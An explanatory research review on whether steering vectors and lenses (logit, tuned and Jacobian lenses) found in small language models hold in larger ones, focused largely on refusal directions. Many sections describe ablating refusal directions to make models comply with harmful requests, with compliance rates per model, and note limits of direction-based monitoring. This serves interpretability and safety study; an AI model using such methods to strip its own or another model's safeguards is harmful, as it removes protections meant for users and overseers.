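# Whether steering and lens findings from small language models hold in frontier models

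## Steering, lenses and three meanings of transfer

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Interpretability research studies how the network gets from prompt to prediction, and much of it relies on steering and lenses. Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its internal activations or removing one from them. Lenses translate the activations into words. Researchers have mostly tried both on open models that run on a few graphics cards, but the assistants people use are much larger. Anyone who hopes to monitor or correct one of those assistants with these tools needs to know which small-model findings still hold there, and the answer depends first on what "hold" means.

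### The residual stream

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which reads it, computes an update and adds that update to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel that does no processing itself, and one layer can influence another only through what it writes there. Within a layer, attention heads move information between the vectors at different token positions, and a second block, the MLP, works on each position separately.

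The stream is hundreds of numbers wide in a small model and can be tens of thousands wide in a large one. In the largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, it is 1,600 numbers wide. After the last of GPT-2's 48 layers, the model rescales the stream's vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. Each row yields one score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

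The individual numbers in the stream have no meaning by themselves. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that acts on it or adds to it, without changing the model's behavior. So the 300th number in one model does not correspond to the 300th in another, and even two training runs of the same design can represent the same concept by unrelated directions.

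### Adding and removing a direction

Most steering vectors come from a subtraction. The researcher picks two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, runs the model on both, records the residual stream at a chosen layer and token position, and averages each set. The difference-in-means direction is one average minus the other:

v = mean(h on set A) − mean(h on set B)

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute a candidate vector at every layer for each chat-template token that follows the instruction. They tested the candidates on held-out prompts and chose the one that best suppressed refusal when removed, provided that it also caused refusal when added and hardly changed the model's answers to harmless requests. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction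 might only block the usual opening words of refusals.

Two operations then test what the direction does. Addition pushes the activation along it, with a steering strength α:

h' = h + αv

Ablation takes out whatever part of the activation lies along it. With r as v scaled to length one, and h·r as the dot product,

h' = h − (h·r)r

This example uses a stream only two numbers wide. Two harmful prompts produce the activations (4, 1) and (6, 3), with mean (5, 2). Two harmless prompts produce (1, −3) and (3, −1), with mean (2, −2). The difference in means is v = (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector along v is r = (0.6, 0.8). A new prompt produces h = (2, 1), whose component along r is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Adding v to h at α = 1 gives (5, 5), whose component along r is 7. Ablating r from h instead gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), whose component along r is zero. Neither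 operation changes the component at right angles to r, along (0.8, −0.6), which stays at 1.

Adding a direction tests whether it is enough to cause the behaviour, while ablating it tests whether the model needs it to produce the behaviour. Arditi and colleagues add their vector at a single layer but ablate the direction at every layer and token position, since a later layer could otherwise write it back into the residual stream.

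The subtraction picks up everything that differs between the two sets of prompts. If the harmful prompts are also longer, v will partly represent length. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists this as the standing weakness of contrastive directions. A hard enough push in any direction will also change what a model writes. Careful researchers therefore repeat the experiment with random vectors of the same magnitude, and attribute to the steering vector only the effect beyond what those produce.

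### Three lenses, one formula

A lens takes an activation h from the middle of the network and turns it into a ranked list of words. The three lenses that matter here all fit one formula and differ only in M:

softmax(W_U norm(M h))

Here norm is the model's own final rescaling step.

For the logit lens, M is the identity, so the formula applies the model's last step directly to h. The blogger nostalgebraist proposed this in *interpreting GPT* (2020), after noticing that GPT-2's middle layers, decoded this way, gave sensible guesses at the next word, which later layers then refined. The readout is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. The lens can work because each layer only adds an update to the stream, and training with weight decay favours many small changes over a few big ones, so the coordinates tend to stay similar from layer to layer. But nostalgebraist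 notes that a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still perform the same computation, in which case the lens would fail completely.

In the toy example, the model has a vocabulary of two words, and W_U has the row (1, 0) for "yes" and (0, 1) for "no". We ignore the rescaling. For h = (2, 1), the logit lens computes scores of 2 and 1, which give "yes" a probability of 73%. But if the later layers rotate every vector 90 degrees anticlockwise, (2, 1) becomes (−1, 2) by the final layer, and the model answers "no" with 95% probability. To read the middle layer correctly, a lens needs an M that includes this rotation.

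Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, learn that correction from data. In the tuned lens, M h stands for A h + b, where the matrix A and constant vector b are fitted separately for each layer. Training keeps the model frozen and adjusts A and b to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the full model's output probabilities. The tuned lens therefore gives the best linear forecast of the model's final prediction from each layer.

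The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, gets its M from cause and effect. Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Nudge the activation at layer ℓ and position t very slightly, and the final-layer activation shifts at that position and at all later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of those shifts per unit of nudge. The J-lens uses its average over positions and over a thousand ordinary text prompts:

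J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t' / ∂h_ℓ,t, over prompts, positions t and positions t' ≥ t

Averaging over many sentences keeps the effects an activation tends to have and removes those specific to one sentence. With M = J_ℓ, the lens lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later, whether or not it says them.

In the toy model the tuned lens and the J-lens would agree, because a quarter-turn is all there is to learn. In a real model they can disagree. To complete the prompt "the animal that spins webs has", a model has to get from webs to spiders before it can get to eight legs. The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, so it can score well by showing "eight" without ever showing "spider". Anthropic's researchers report that the tuned lens tended to "skip ahead" to the output in their tests, and they prefer even the plain logit lens for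 looking at intermediate steps. They built the competing J-lens, so their preference deserves some caution, but their objection follows from how Belrose and colleagues train the tuned lens. The tuned lens is still well suited to finding out when a model settles on its answer.

The J-lens can identify a concept only if a single token stands for it, and it misses anything the model represents in a form that can't readily be put into words. It also provides steering vectors. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to a token, and researchers add or ablate it like any other direction.

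### What "it transfers" can mean

A study that finds a steering vector for refusal in a 2-billion-parameter model may reveal little about a model a hundred times the size. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) argues that the field has no settled way to judge how far such findings generalize, partly because two models can share a mechanism in one respect and differ in another. A component may do the same job in both, sit at the same depth, appear at the same stage of training, connect to the same neighbours or occupy a similar region of the weights. Trott tested timing and depth for attention heads that look back at the preceding token, using nine training runs of each of four small Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The heads emerged at about the same time in all four models, after roughly two billion tokens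 of text, but their position in the network varied a good deal more. Since these models are very similar and were trained on the same data, a claim of the form "this happens at layer 12" looks fragile even before it is extended to a much larger model.

For steering and lenses, it helps to keep three claims apart.

The weakest meaning of transfer is that the same procedure works on a larger model. The researcher collects new activations from the larger model and computes a new vector or lens from them, so only the procedure carries over. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of transfer in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, repeating one steering method on Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. An engineer who wants to steer a particular model often needs nothing more.

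A larger claim is that the finding recurs, meaning that researchers reach the same conclusion about how the model works, for example that one direction is enough to control refusal, or that concepts appear in the middle layers before the answer does. A recipe can work on another model and produce a different finding. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) looked for neurons that respond to the size of numbers in 17 models, from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, and found them in every one. But the neurons' typical response pattern varied by model family. Among the 30 best-tuned neurons, ones that peak at a middle value were common in Llama, Phi and Mistral models but rare or absent in Qwen models, whose top neurons respond either more and more or less and less as the number grows. So the finding that models have number neurons recurred, but the finding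 that these neurons peak at a preferred number did not recur everywhere.

The most literal claim is that the vector itself works in another model. It cannot do so directly. As *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains, the two models' activations lie in spaces with different dimensions and different coordinates, so a vector from one is meaningless in the other, and usually the wrong length as a list. The researcher has to run both models on the same texts and fit a linear map T from the activations of model A to those of model B. The carried vector is then

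v_B = T v_A

Fitted maps usually also include a constant offset, but a steering vector is a difference between two points, so the offset cancels. *VERS* (2026) maps a direction from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into larger Qwen3 models of up to 235 billion parameters, and tunes the steering strength separately for each. A base model and its post-trained version share an ancestry and a set of coordinates, so researchers can try copying a vector or lens from one to the other without a map.

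Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, measure success by recovery, the share of the target model's own steering effect that the carried direction reproduces:

R = (E_carried − E_0) / (E_native − E_0)

E_0 is how often the behaviour occurs with no intervention, E_native is how often it occurs under a vector built in the target model, and E_carried is how often it occurs under a vector carried over from another model. If a model refuses 0% of harmless requests normally, 80% under its own refusal direction and 40% under a carried one, recovery is 50%. The measure makes sense only when the target's own vector works, because otherwise the denominator, E_native − E_0, is close to zero.

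None of these claims implies the others. The same recipe could work in two models whose activations no linear map can align. If a vector carried from one model to another has the same effect in both, their directions correspond closely enough to produce that effect, but the models may still represent the concept differently. Armstrong and colleagues concede that anyone with the right prompts could find a refusal direction directly in the target model, so carrying one across is mainly interesting as evidence that the two models' mechanisms match.

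### Size classes, and why small models dominate

| Size class | Parameters | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-billion | under 1B | Pythia 14M to 410M, Qwen3-0.6B |
| Small | 1B to 10B | Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B |
| Mid-size | over 10B to about 100B | Gemma-2-27B, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-72B |
| Frontier | the leading laboratories' production models, mostly of undisclosed size | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 |

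A few open models, including Llama 3.1 405B and the largest Qwen3, fall between the last two rows. They are far bigger than the models most researchers study, but they are not the leading laboratories' production systems, so it is safest to refer to them by name.

Steering and lenses both need access to activations, which the companies that build frontier models do not give to outsiders. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) concludes that closed models are generally unsuitable for interpretability research for this reason. Nearly all direct evidence about frontier models therefore comes from the companies that build them.

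Researchers don't need permission to study open-weight models, but they still need the hardware to run them. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) reports that a laboratory with high-end graphics cards can study models of up to 70 billion parameters, but that larger models are much harder to study, since just running one with 530 billion parameters takes a terabyte of graphics memory spread over several machines. By comparison, Trott ran the whole Pythia analysis on a 2022 Mac laptop. *NNsight and NDIF* also surveys 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% still studied models that scored under 40% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%. The survey is two years old, and both the models researchers study and the ones they would like to study have improved since.

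Some of the preference for small models is deliberate. Elhage and colleagues began with transformers of at most two layers, without MLP blocks, because they thought research should start with the simplest models and could work up from there. Computing time is a weaker reason to use small models for steering research, because Arditi and colleagues can search a 72-billion-parameter model for a refusal direction in about an hour once the model is running.

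### What else changes when size changes

A tool can look better or worse in a larger model for reasons that have little to do with scale.

Sometimes the smaller model lacks the behaviour. In tests by Armstrong and colleagues, Mistral-7B refused only 9% of harmful prompts, which left little refusal for ablation to remove. They also built a direction meant to pick out correct answers and tested it on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. With it, Llama-3.2-1B's score fell from 37% to 34% and Qwen2.5-1.5B's rose from 45% to 49%, while every larger model gained at least 12 points. Perhaps the two smallest models do not represent correctness in this way, or perhaps they know too little science for the direction to capture much. Armstrong and colleagues leave such cases out of their averages, which is right for measuring recovery but biases the sample towards capable models. Arditi and colleagues'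 13 chat models start at 1.8 billion parameters, so their evidence does not cover models with fewer than a billion.

Differences in depth also complicate comparisons between models. Layer 14 is halfway up the 28-layer Gemma 7B but less than a fifth of the way up an 80-layer model. Researchers therefore match layers by relative depth, and Anthropic's J-lens work renumbers them from 0 to 100 to do this. But the suitable relative depth also varies between models. The refusal directions that Arditi and colleagues selected came from a relative depth of 0.44 in Llama-2 7B, 0.65 in the 13B version, 0.26 in the 70B version and 0.78 in Qwen 72B. Armstrong and colleagues could use the midpoint for refusal in ten of their models, but needed 0.75 for Qwen2.5-72B because its own direction did not work at the midpoint. A study that fixes one relative depth for all models may compare one model at its best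 layer with another at a poor one. Choosing each model's layer on some prompts and scoring it on others avoids this but takes more compute.

Activations also differ in length. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports that they grow exponentially with depth in every model tested, and at different rates even within one family. In the toy example, v had length 5 and h had length 2.2, so the push was more than twice as large as the activation it acted on. In a stream with a typical length of 50, the same v would be a nudge of one tenth. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) makes the general point that a single fixed α can be negligible in one place and overwhelming in another. The usual cure is to state steering strength as a fraction c of the activation's length:

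h' = h + c‖h‖r

Armstrong and colleagues do much the same, using the median length on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues found that the length of the raw difference-in-means vector ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation's length across five Qwen3 models, with no clear relation to model size. An experimenter who set α = 1 for all five would unknowingly have steered some of them twice as hard as others.

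Models of different sizes often differ in other ways too. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared circuits, small groups of components that carry out one task together, in six models, and found that the type of attention predicted their structure more reliably than parameter count did. In models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share keys and values to save memory, the circuits were concentrated in one or two heads. In models with the older multi-head design, they were diffuse and hard to break. Someone comparing an old small model with a new large one could easily have attributed this difference to size. Comparing models within one family is better, but Wu and colleagues warn that even the Qwen3 sizes were trained separately, and that their data and training recipes may differ.

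Studies that span many model sizes often mix base and post-trained models. In Wu and colleagues' set, the Qwen models and Phi-4 are base models and the rest are post-trained. The largest models also tend to run at reduced numerical precision so that they fit in memory. The reduced precision may be harmless. When Wu and colleagues ran a 32-billion-parameter model with and without it, the steering effect was 4.9 in one case and 4.3 in the other, with overlapping error bars.

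## Refusal directions tested model by model

Refusal is easy to compare across models because nearly every chat model refuses some requests and researchers can count the refusals. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found a refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models: Qwen at 1.8, 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters, Yi at 6 and 34 billion, Gemma at 2 and 7 billion, Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion, and Llama 3 at 8 and 70 billion. They computed a new direction for every model, so the study shows that the method works and the finding recurs across these sizes, but not that one model's direction corresponds to another's.

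"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tested each model's direction on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. In all 13 models, ablating the direction sharply reduced refusals of the harmful requests, and adding it caused refusals of the harmless ones. The paper also ran a safety classifier on the answers, because a model that produces gibberish after ablation would also count as not refusing.

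In Qwen, size made little difference to the effect of ablation. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the ablated models complied with 79% of requests at 7 billion parameters, 84% at 14 billion and 78% at 72 billion. In Llama 2, run with its default system prompt, which includes an instruction to be safe, compliance fell from 23% at 7 billion to 7% at 13 billion and 4% at 70 billion. Without that prompt, the same three models complied with 80%, 61% and 63%, so most of the larger models' apparent resistance came from the prompt. Ali and colleagues also found that steering weakened with size in Llama 2, but the Qwen results suggest that Llama 2 may not be typical.

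### Above and below the original range

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, applied the same method to Qwen1.5-0.5B, a chat model with half a billion parameters, which is smaller than any of the 13 models. Ablation cut its refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 4%, and addition raised its refusals of harmless ones from 3% to 68%. For Llama-3.1-8B, ablation cut refusals from 98% to 1%, and addition raised them from 0% to 100%. So the direction exists at half a billion parameters and passes both causal tests, though addition has a weaker effect. However, Du and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I can't". This method doesn't distinguish useful answers from muddled ones, which a very small model is more likely to produce.

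*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which tried to remove refusal from a range of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, reports failures on the smallest and largest, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama 3.1 405B. Removal has therefore worked on one half-billion-parameter Qwen model and failed on another, two generations apart. There is no obvious size below which the direction disappears, but one success is too little evidence that every model that small has one. The failure at 405 billion parameters is harder to interpret, because that model may have no single direction that controls refusal, or the search may have missed it. Either way, a result confirmed at 72 billion parameters may not extend to a model more than five times as large.

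*Refusal Steering* (2025) studies a narrower behaviour, refusal of politically sensitive questions, in an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3-Next model and two 4-billion-parameter models. In the large model, steering with a plain difference in means worked when the refused and answered prompts formed two clearly separate groups. On a more varied set of prompts it generalized badly, and the model still refused 59% of the sensitive questions under strong steering. A refined version that also uses neutral prompts did better. In the two small models, it reduced refusals from 81% to 35% and from 89% to 33%.

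The simple recipe's failure at 80 billion parameters can't be attributed to model size, because the small models received only the refined version on the varied prompts. It is also unclear whether the large model should count as large, since it uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for any one token. The clearer lesson is that a direction computed from two tidy groups of prompts may not control refusal on other prompts.

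### The odd results in small Llama models

*Refusal Structure Across Models*, an independent researcher's online write-up, provides the best evidence that small models might differ in kind. It repeats the ablation test on seven models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, using a language model to grade how far each ablated model complied with harmful requests. The table gives the result for the most effective single direction in each model.

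| Model | Peak compliance |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 96% |
| Qwen-1.8B | 90% |
| Gemma 2B | 90% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% |

In the two smallest Llamas, the refusal directions also differed from layer to layer, whereas in the 8B model they converged on one. The author infers that refusal in the small Llamas spans several dimensions, and suggests that training choices or scale may be the cause.

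Size alone can't explain this, because the 1.7B Qwen complied far more than the 3B Llama. Model family alone can't explain it either, because the 8B Llama behaved like the Qwens. The difference could also come from how the models were made. Meta produced the 1B and 3B Llamas, but not the 8B, by pruning a larger Llama and training them to imitate bigger ones. The evidence that refusal spans several dimensions is also weak. Ablating four directions at once in the 1B model raised compliance to only 36%, which leaves most of the refusal unexplained.

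Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, controlled refusal with a single difference-in-means vector in Llama-3.2-3B, a model that the replication classed as having no refusal direction. Subtracting the vector raised compliance with harmful requests to 85%, and adding it lowered compliance with harmless ones to 3%. The two studies most likely differ because of how each looked for the direction. Cheng et al. searched more carefully, testing several token positions for the best vector, while the replication used only the last one. Cheng et al. also subtracted a fixed amount instead of ablating, which can push an activation well past the point where its component along the direction is zero, so their result does not prove that ablation would have worked.

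The same problem arises with Llama-3.1-8B, from which three teams have tried removing the refusal direction. Du and colleagues cut refusals to 1%, and the replication reached 80% compliance, but *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reduced refusals only from 90% to 47.5%. All three used the same model, so neither size nor family can explain the gap. An important difference in method is that Du and colleagues ablated the direction at every layer, while Reblitz-Richardson altered the weights of just one.

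When the method is held fixed, the results do seem to depend on model family. The same one-layer edit cut refusals from 57.5% to zero in OLMo-3-7B and from 100% to zero in Qwen2.5-7B, two models of nearly the same size as the Llama. The edit had a side effect only in the Llama, whose accuracy on a set of moral judgments fell from 75% to 60%. Ablating random directions of the same magnitude left that accuracy at about 75%. Reblitz-Richardson argues that Llama's refusals depend on broader moral content and are determined earlier in the network, so removing refusal damages more of what surrounds it.

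On this evidence, the spread-out refusal of small Llamas is not a general property of small models. One person's replication with machine-graded answers is enough to show that the result is worth checking, and grading noise is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 15% against 90%. But the replication can't separate the effect of size from that of training history, because its only three Llamas differ in both.

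### When there is no refusal to remove

Some small models refuse too few harmful prompts to be tested. In *Does a single direction mediate refusal?*, a reproduction on a single consumer graphics card, Leung (2026) decided in advance to count ablation results only for models that normally refused at least half of the harmful prompts. Gemma 3 1B refused about 40%, so Leung recorded that the test could not be done.

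Ablation has a floor effect because it can't lower refusals below zero. A model that refuses 40 prompts in 100 can show a drop of at most 40 points, even if a direction completely controls its behaviour. Mistral-7B refused 9% of harmful prompts in the tests by Armstrong and colleagues, so its largest possible drop is nine points. A fall from nine refusals to four could easily be chance. Such a small drop reflects how rarely the model was trained to refuse, and isn't evidence that the direction has a weak effect.

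Leung then tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, which refused every harmful prompt. Ablating the refusal direction reduced refusals to zero, while ablating a random direction left them at 100%. Adding the refusal direction raised refusals of harmless prompts from 16% to 84%, compared with 9% for a random vector of the same length. A second run with new prompts gave similar results. The experiment is small and scores refusals by crude phrase matching, but its random control makes it stronger evidence than many larger replications that lack one.

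Floor effects also occur in larger models. OLMo-3-7B refused 25% of requests on one of Reblitz-Richardson's prompt sets, which included borderline cases, and 57.5% on another. Ablation eliminated refusals on both, so the two drops differ only because the starting rates did. Comparing their sizes could wrongly suggest that ablation was more than twice as effective on the second set.

The addition test can detect an effect even in a model that never refuses, because refusals can still increase. But addition alone is weaker evidence, because a vector that makes apologetic openings more likely could produce the words of a refusal without being part of what normally makes the model refuse.

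This method can't find a refusal direction in a model without safety training. DistilGPT-2, a compressed version of GPT-2 with 82 million parameters, only continues text. Subtracting its average activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful prompts still produces a vector, because two averages are almost never identical. The vector may even sort new prompts correctly and match vectors from larger models on which prompts look harmful. This is expected if the two sets of prompts differ in topic or phrasing, because any competent language model represents those. But we can't learn how a model refuses from this vector, because DistilGPT-2 has no refusal behavior for it to cause.

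Directions extracted from tiny text-continuation models add nothing to the evidence on refusal below a billion parameters, which comes from the two half-billion-parameter Qwen chat models. Even in models that do refuse, a direction that identifies refusals well may steer behaviour poorly. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares six ways of finding a direction for "I don't know" answers in Qwen3-1.7B. One of them, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's activations), separated refusals from other answers as well as any other method, but had the least effect on behaviour when used to steer.

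### One direction or several

Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction is enough to control refusal. Their experiments don't show that a model represents refusal along only one direction, although their paper's title can easily be read that way. Later work suggests that this stronger claim is false.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) built a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of non-compliance in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. These kinds covered hate speech, help with crimes, questions too incomplete to answer, and requests that treat the model as human, among others. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In Gemma, typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few pairs were almost at right angles. The directions for safety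 refusals were more similar to one another than to those for refusals due to lack of ability or information.

Adding these directions nevertheless had much the same effect. The test set of 200 prompts contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, chosen so that each unsteered model refused half of both. In Gemma, all 11 directions pushed refusals above 90% on both. The directions differed in the kind of refusal they produced. One led to remarks about not being human, another to terse confusion, and another to warnings about the law. The summary "one control knob" leaves out exceptions to this pattern. In Qwen, the direction for incomplete requests had practically no effect, and refusals stayed at about half.

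Ablation gave less uniform results. Ablating a direction computed from a single category removed at most 14% of Gemma's refusals of harmful prompts and at most 39% of Llama's, though ablating one removed 73.5% of Qwen's. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories removed 81% of these refusals in Gemma, 69.5% in Llama and 87% in Qwen.

Geometry explains part of the contrast. If two unit directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding the first to an activation also moves it half as far along the second, and doubling the steering strength makes up the shortfall. Ablating the first shortens a vector that lies along the second by only a quarter in that direction (0.5 × 0.5), and no multiplier can increase that. Different directions can therefore look interchangeable when added but unrelated when ablated. The mixed direction does better because averaging over many kinds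 of refusal tends to cancel what is specific to each.

The low figures for single categories still call for caution. Joad and colleagues used only 32 prompts on each side of the subtraction, a quarter as many as Arditi and colleagues, and also report that ablating the general safety direction made refusals on safety prompts collapse. Their results qualify the original finding. One direction can still remove most refusals, provided that it is computed from a wide enough range of them.

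Cheng and colleagues suggest that dissimilar steering vectors can have similar effects because they act through largely the same circuit. In Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, they traced which connections between components carry the effect of steering to the output. A circuit of about 10% of the connections was enough to reproduce 85% of the effect. In the two smaller models, they then compared difference-in-means vectors with vectors trained in two other ways. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits overlapped by about 90% or more. A circuit found with one vector also worked for the others, while random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect.

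Cheng and colleagues could also set about 85% of the numbers in the Gemma vectors to zero, 96% in Llama's and 88% in Qwen's, and keep most of the steering effect. In Llama, nine numbers out of 3,072 did nearly as well as the whole vector on one benchmark. Part of this is less striking because dropping the smallest numbers works up to about 80%. There is no trend with size, since Llama, the middle model in size, has the sparsest vector. Three models from three families could hardly establish a trend anyway.

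According to *Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognizing harm from one for refusing. In Zhao and colleagues' account, a model can still represent a request as harmful after an intervention has stopped it from refusing. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that a probe using the whole activation predicted refusal better than any single direction in Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, though not in SmolLM2-1.7B.

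How researchers count refusals also affects this dispute. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), a study of Gemma-2-9B, distinguishes formal refusals from deflections, in which the model changes the subject or reframes the request. On one group of prompts, ablation reduced formal refusals from 65% to 40%, while deflections rose from 35% to 50% and only 10% of the answers became neither. A score based on stock phrases would record a 25-point drop in refusal, even though most of that drop was a shift from formal refusal to deflection.

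Having several refusal directions may matter little to someone who only wants to switch refusal on or off. It matters more for monitoring, since a monitor that watches one direction could miss a kind of refusal, or a recognition of harm, that the model represents elsewhere. It is not known whether larger models have the same balance of shared control and separate directions. Joad and colleagues expressly make no claim about models of 70 billion parameters or more, where they think the directions might have more distinct effects.

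### Models that reason before they refuse

All 13 of the original models answer directly, but many newer ones first write out a chain of thought. In these newer models, the single direction seems less reliable, even at sizes where it used to work. GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, is well within the size range that Arditi and colleagues covered, but Reblitz-Richardson found no single direction that removed its refusals. The attempt changed the outcome for only 4% of prompts. In small tests, the content of the model's reasoning could also make it more or less likely to refuse. If the decision to refuse remains open while the model writes, a direction computed from the end of the prompt is poorly suited to changing it.

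*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) points to the same conclusion. Refusal directions computed at the end of the prompt had little similarity to those computed during the chain of thought, which suggests that more than one direction contributes to the decision to refuse. Ablating the chain-of-thought direction in four models also generally lowered their scores on mathematics, science and general reasoning tests unrelated to harmful requests. In older chat models, Arditi and colleagues had found that ablation barely changed most benchmark scores.

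## Steering strength compared across model sizes

The refusal studies mostly test whether a direction works at all. Comparing how strongly it works in large and small models is harder, because the result depends on the steering strength, the layer and the scoring method. The main evidence that steering weakens with size comes from Ali and colleagues, who applied the same steering method to the chat versions of Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

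### The decline in Llama 2

Each test question came with two answers for the model to choose between. For example, a question asking for help with stealing money came with (A), a refusal, and (B), an offer of tips. At each layer, Ali and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction from the compliant answers to the refusing ones, using the last token. They then added or subtracted this vector at every token position of a single layer and measured how much the probability of the refusing answer changed. They repeated this for every layer of all three models.

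The peak effect shrank as the models grew. Ali and colleagues fitted a curve to the decline, with y as the peak effect and x as the number of parameters in billions:

y = 0.081 + 2.4 e^(−0.42x)

The fitted curve gives an effect of about 0.21 at 7 billion parameters, 0.09 at 13 billion and 0.08 at 70 billion. Nearly all of the decline therefore occurs between 7 and 13 billion, even though the step from 13 to 70 billion is much larger. A curve with three adjustable numbers can fit almost any three decreasing values, so the good fit is not evidence that the effect declines exponentially, and the curve cannot be used to predict the effect in a larger model.

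At all three sizes, steering away from refusal worked better than steering towards it. Ali and colleagues suggest that chat training had already pushed the models close to maximum refusal, leaving more room to reduce refusal than to increase it. Any score with an upper limit can produce this asymmetry, just as floor effects limit the drop that ablation can show. The asymmetry may therefore reflect the models' starting point more than the steering direction. Ali and colleagues want tests on other behaviours before drawing a conclusion.

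They also suggest that the decline occurs because a larger model performs more computation after the layer where the vector is added, which may "drown out" the vector. They did not test this. Adding the vector at several layers or increasing its magnitude would help distinguish this explanation from the possibility that the vector was too weak to begin with, but they leave both experiments to future work.

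The study covers one behaviour in one old model family, Llama 2, and the earlier Qwen ablation results suggested that this family may not be typical. The steering strength is also a problem.

### The same vector in a longer stream

Suppose a steering vector has length 5. It is half as long as the activation it changes in a model whose residual stream has a typical length of 10, but only a twentieth as long in a model where the typical length is 100. If the vector is at right angles to the activation, adding it turns the activation by about 27 degrees in the first model and 3 degrees in the second. The angle matters because each layer rescales its input before using it. An experimenter who used this vector in both models could easily conclude that the second is harder to steer.

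Ali and colleagues standardized the length of their vectors to the average difference between paired activations, not to the length of the residual stream. They don't report how large the added vectors were relative to the stream, so weaker steering in the larger models could account for some or all of the decline.

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that in Llama and Qwen models the first token of a prompt can have a disproportionately long activation. Including that token when averaging the stream's length would overstate the typical length and make a push scaled to it too strong. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) measures the average length on unsteered text and reports each push both as a raw multiplier and as a fraction of that length, so readers can compare models.

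Testing models at only one steering strength isn't enough to compare them, even if that strength is properly scaled. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), the probability that a model expresses a concept follows an S-shaped curve as the multiplier grows. The same strength could therefore put one model on the flat start of its curve and another on the steep part. A fair comparison needs each model's whole curve, or at least its peak.

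Wu and colleagues tested how much these choices matter in Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They built a difference-in-means direction for a concept such as Paris, added it to the models' activations on neutral prompts, and measured how much it raised the log-probability of words for Paris relative to those for a control concept such as Tokyo.

They also ran a cruder version with raw vectors, a fixed multiplier and a score based only on the probability of the target's first token, and found that the effect rose steadily with model size. Correcting the units, the score, or the fixed choice of layer and strength removed the trend. Careless measurement can therefore make larger models look easier to steer, and Wu and colleagues point out that it can also make them look harder.

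The choice of layer and strength could also create a false decline in steering success as models get larger. Wu and colleagues first steered every model at a layer two-thirds of the way up, adding a vector of the same length as the activation. The share of concepts that passed their controls was 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25%, from the smallest model to the largest. They then took a larger set of concepts, used some to choose the layer and strength, and tested those settings on the rest. The pass rates rose to 71%, 100%, 79%, 79% and 75%, and every model's best layer was about four-fifths of the way up.

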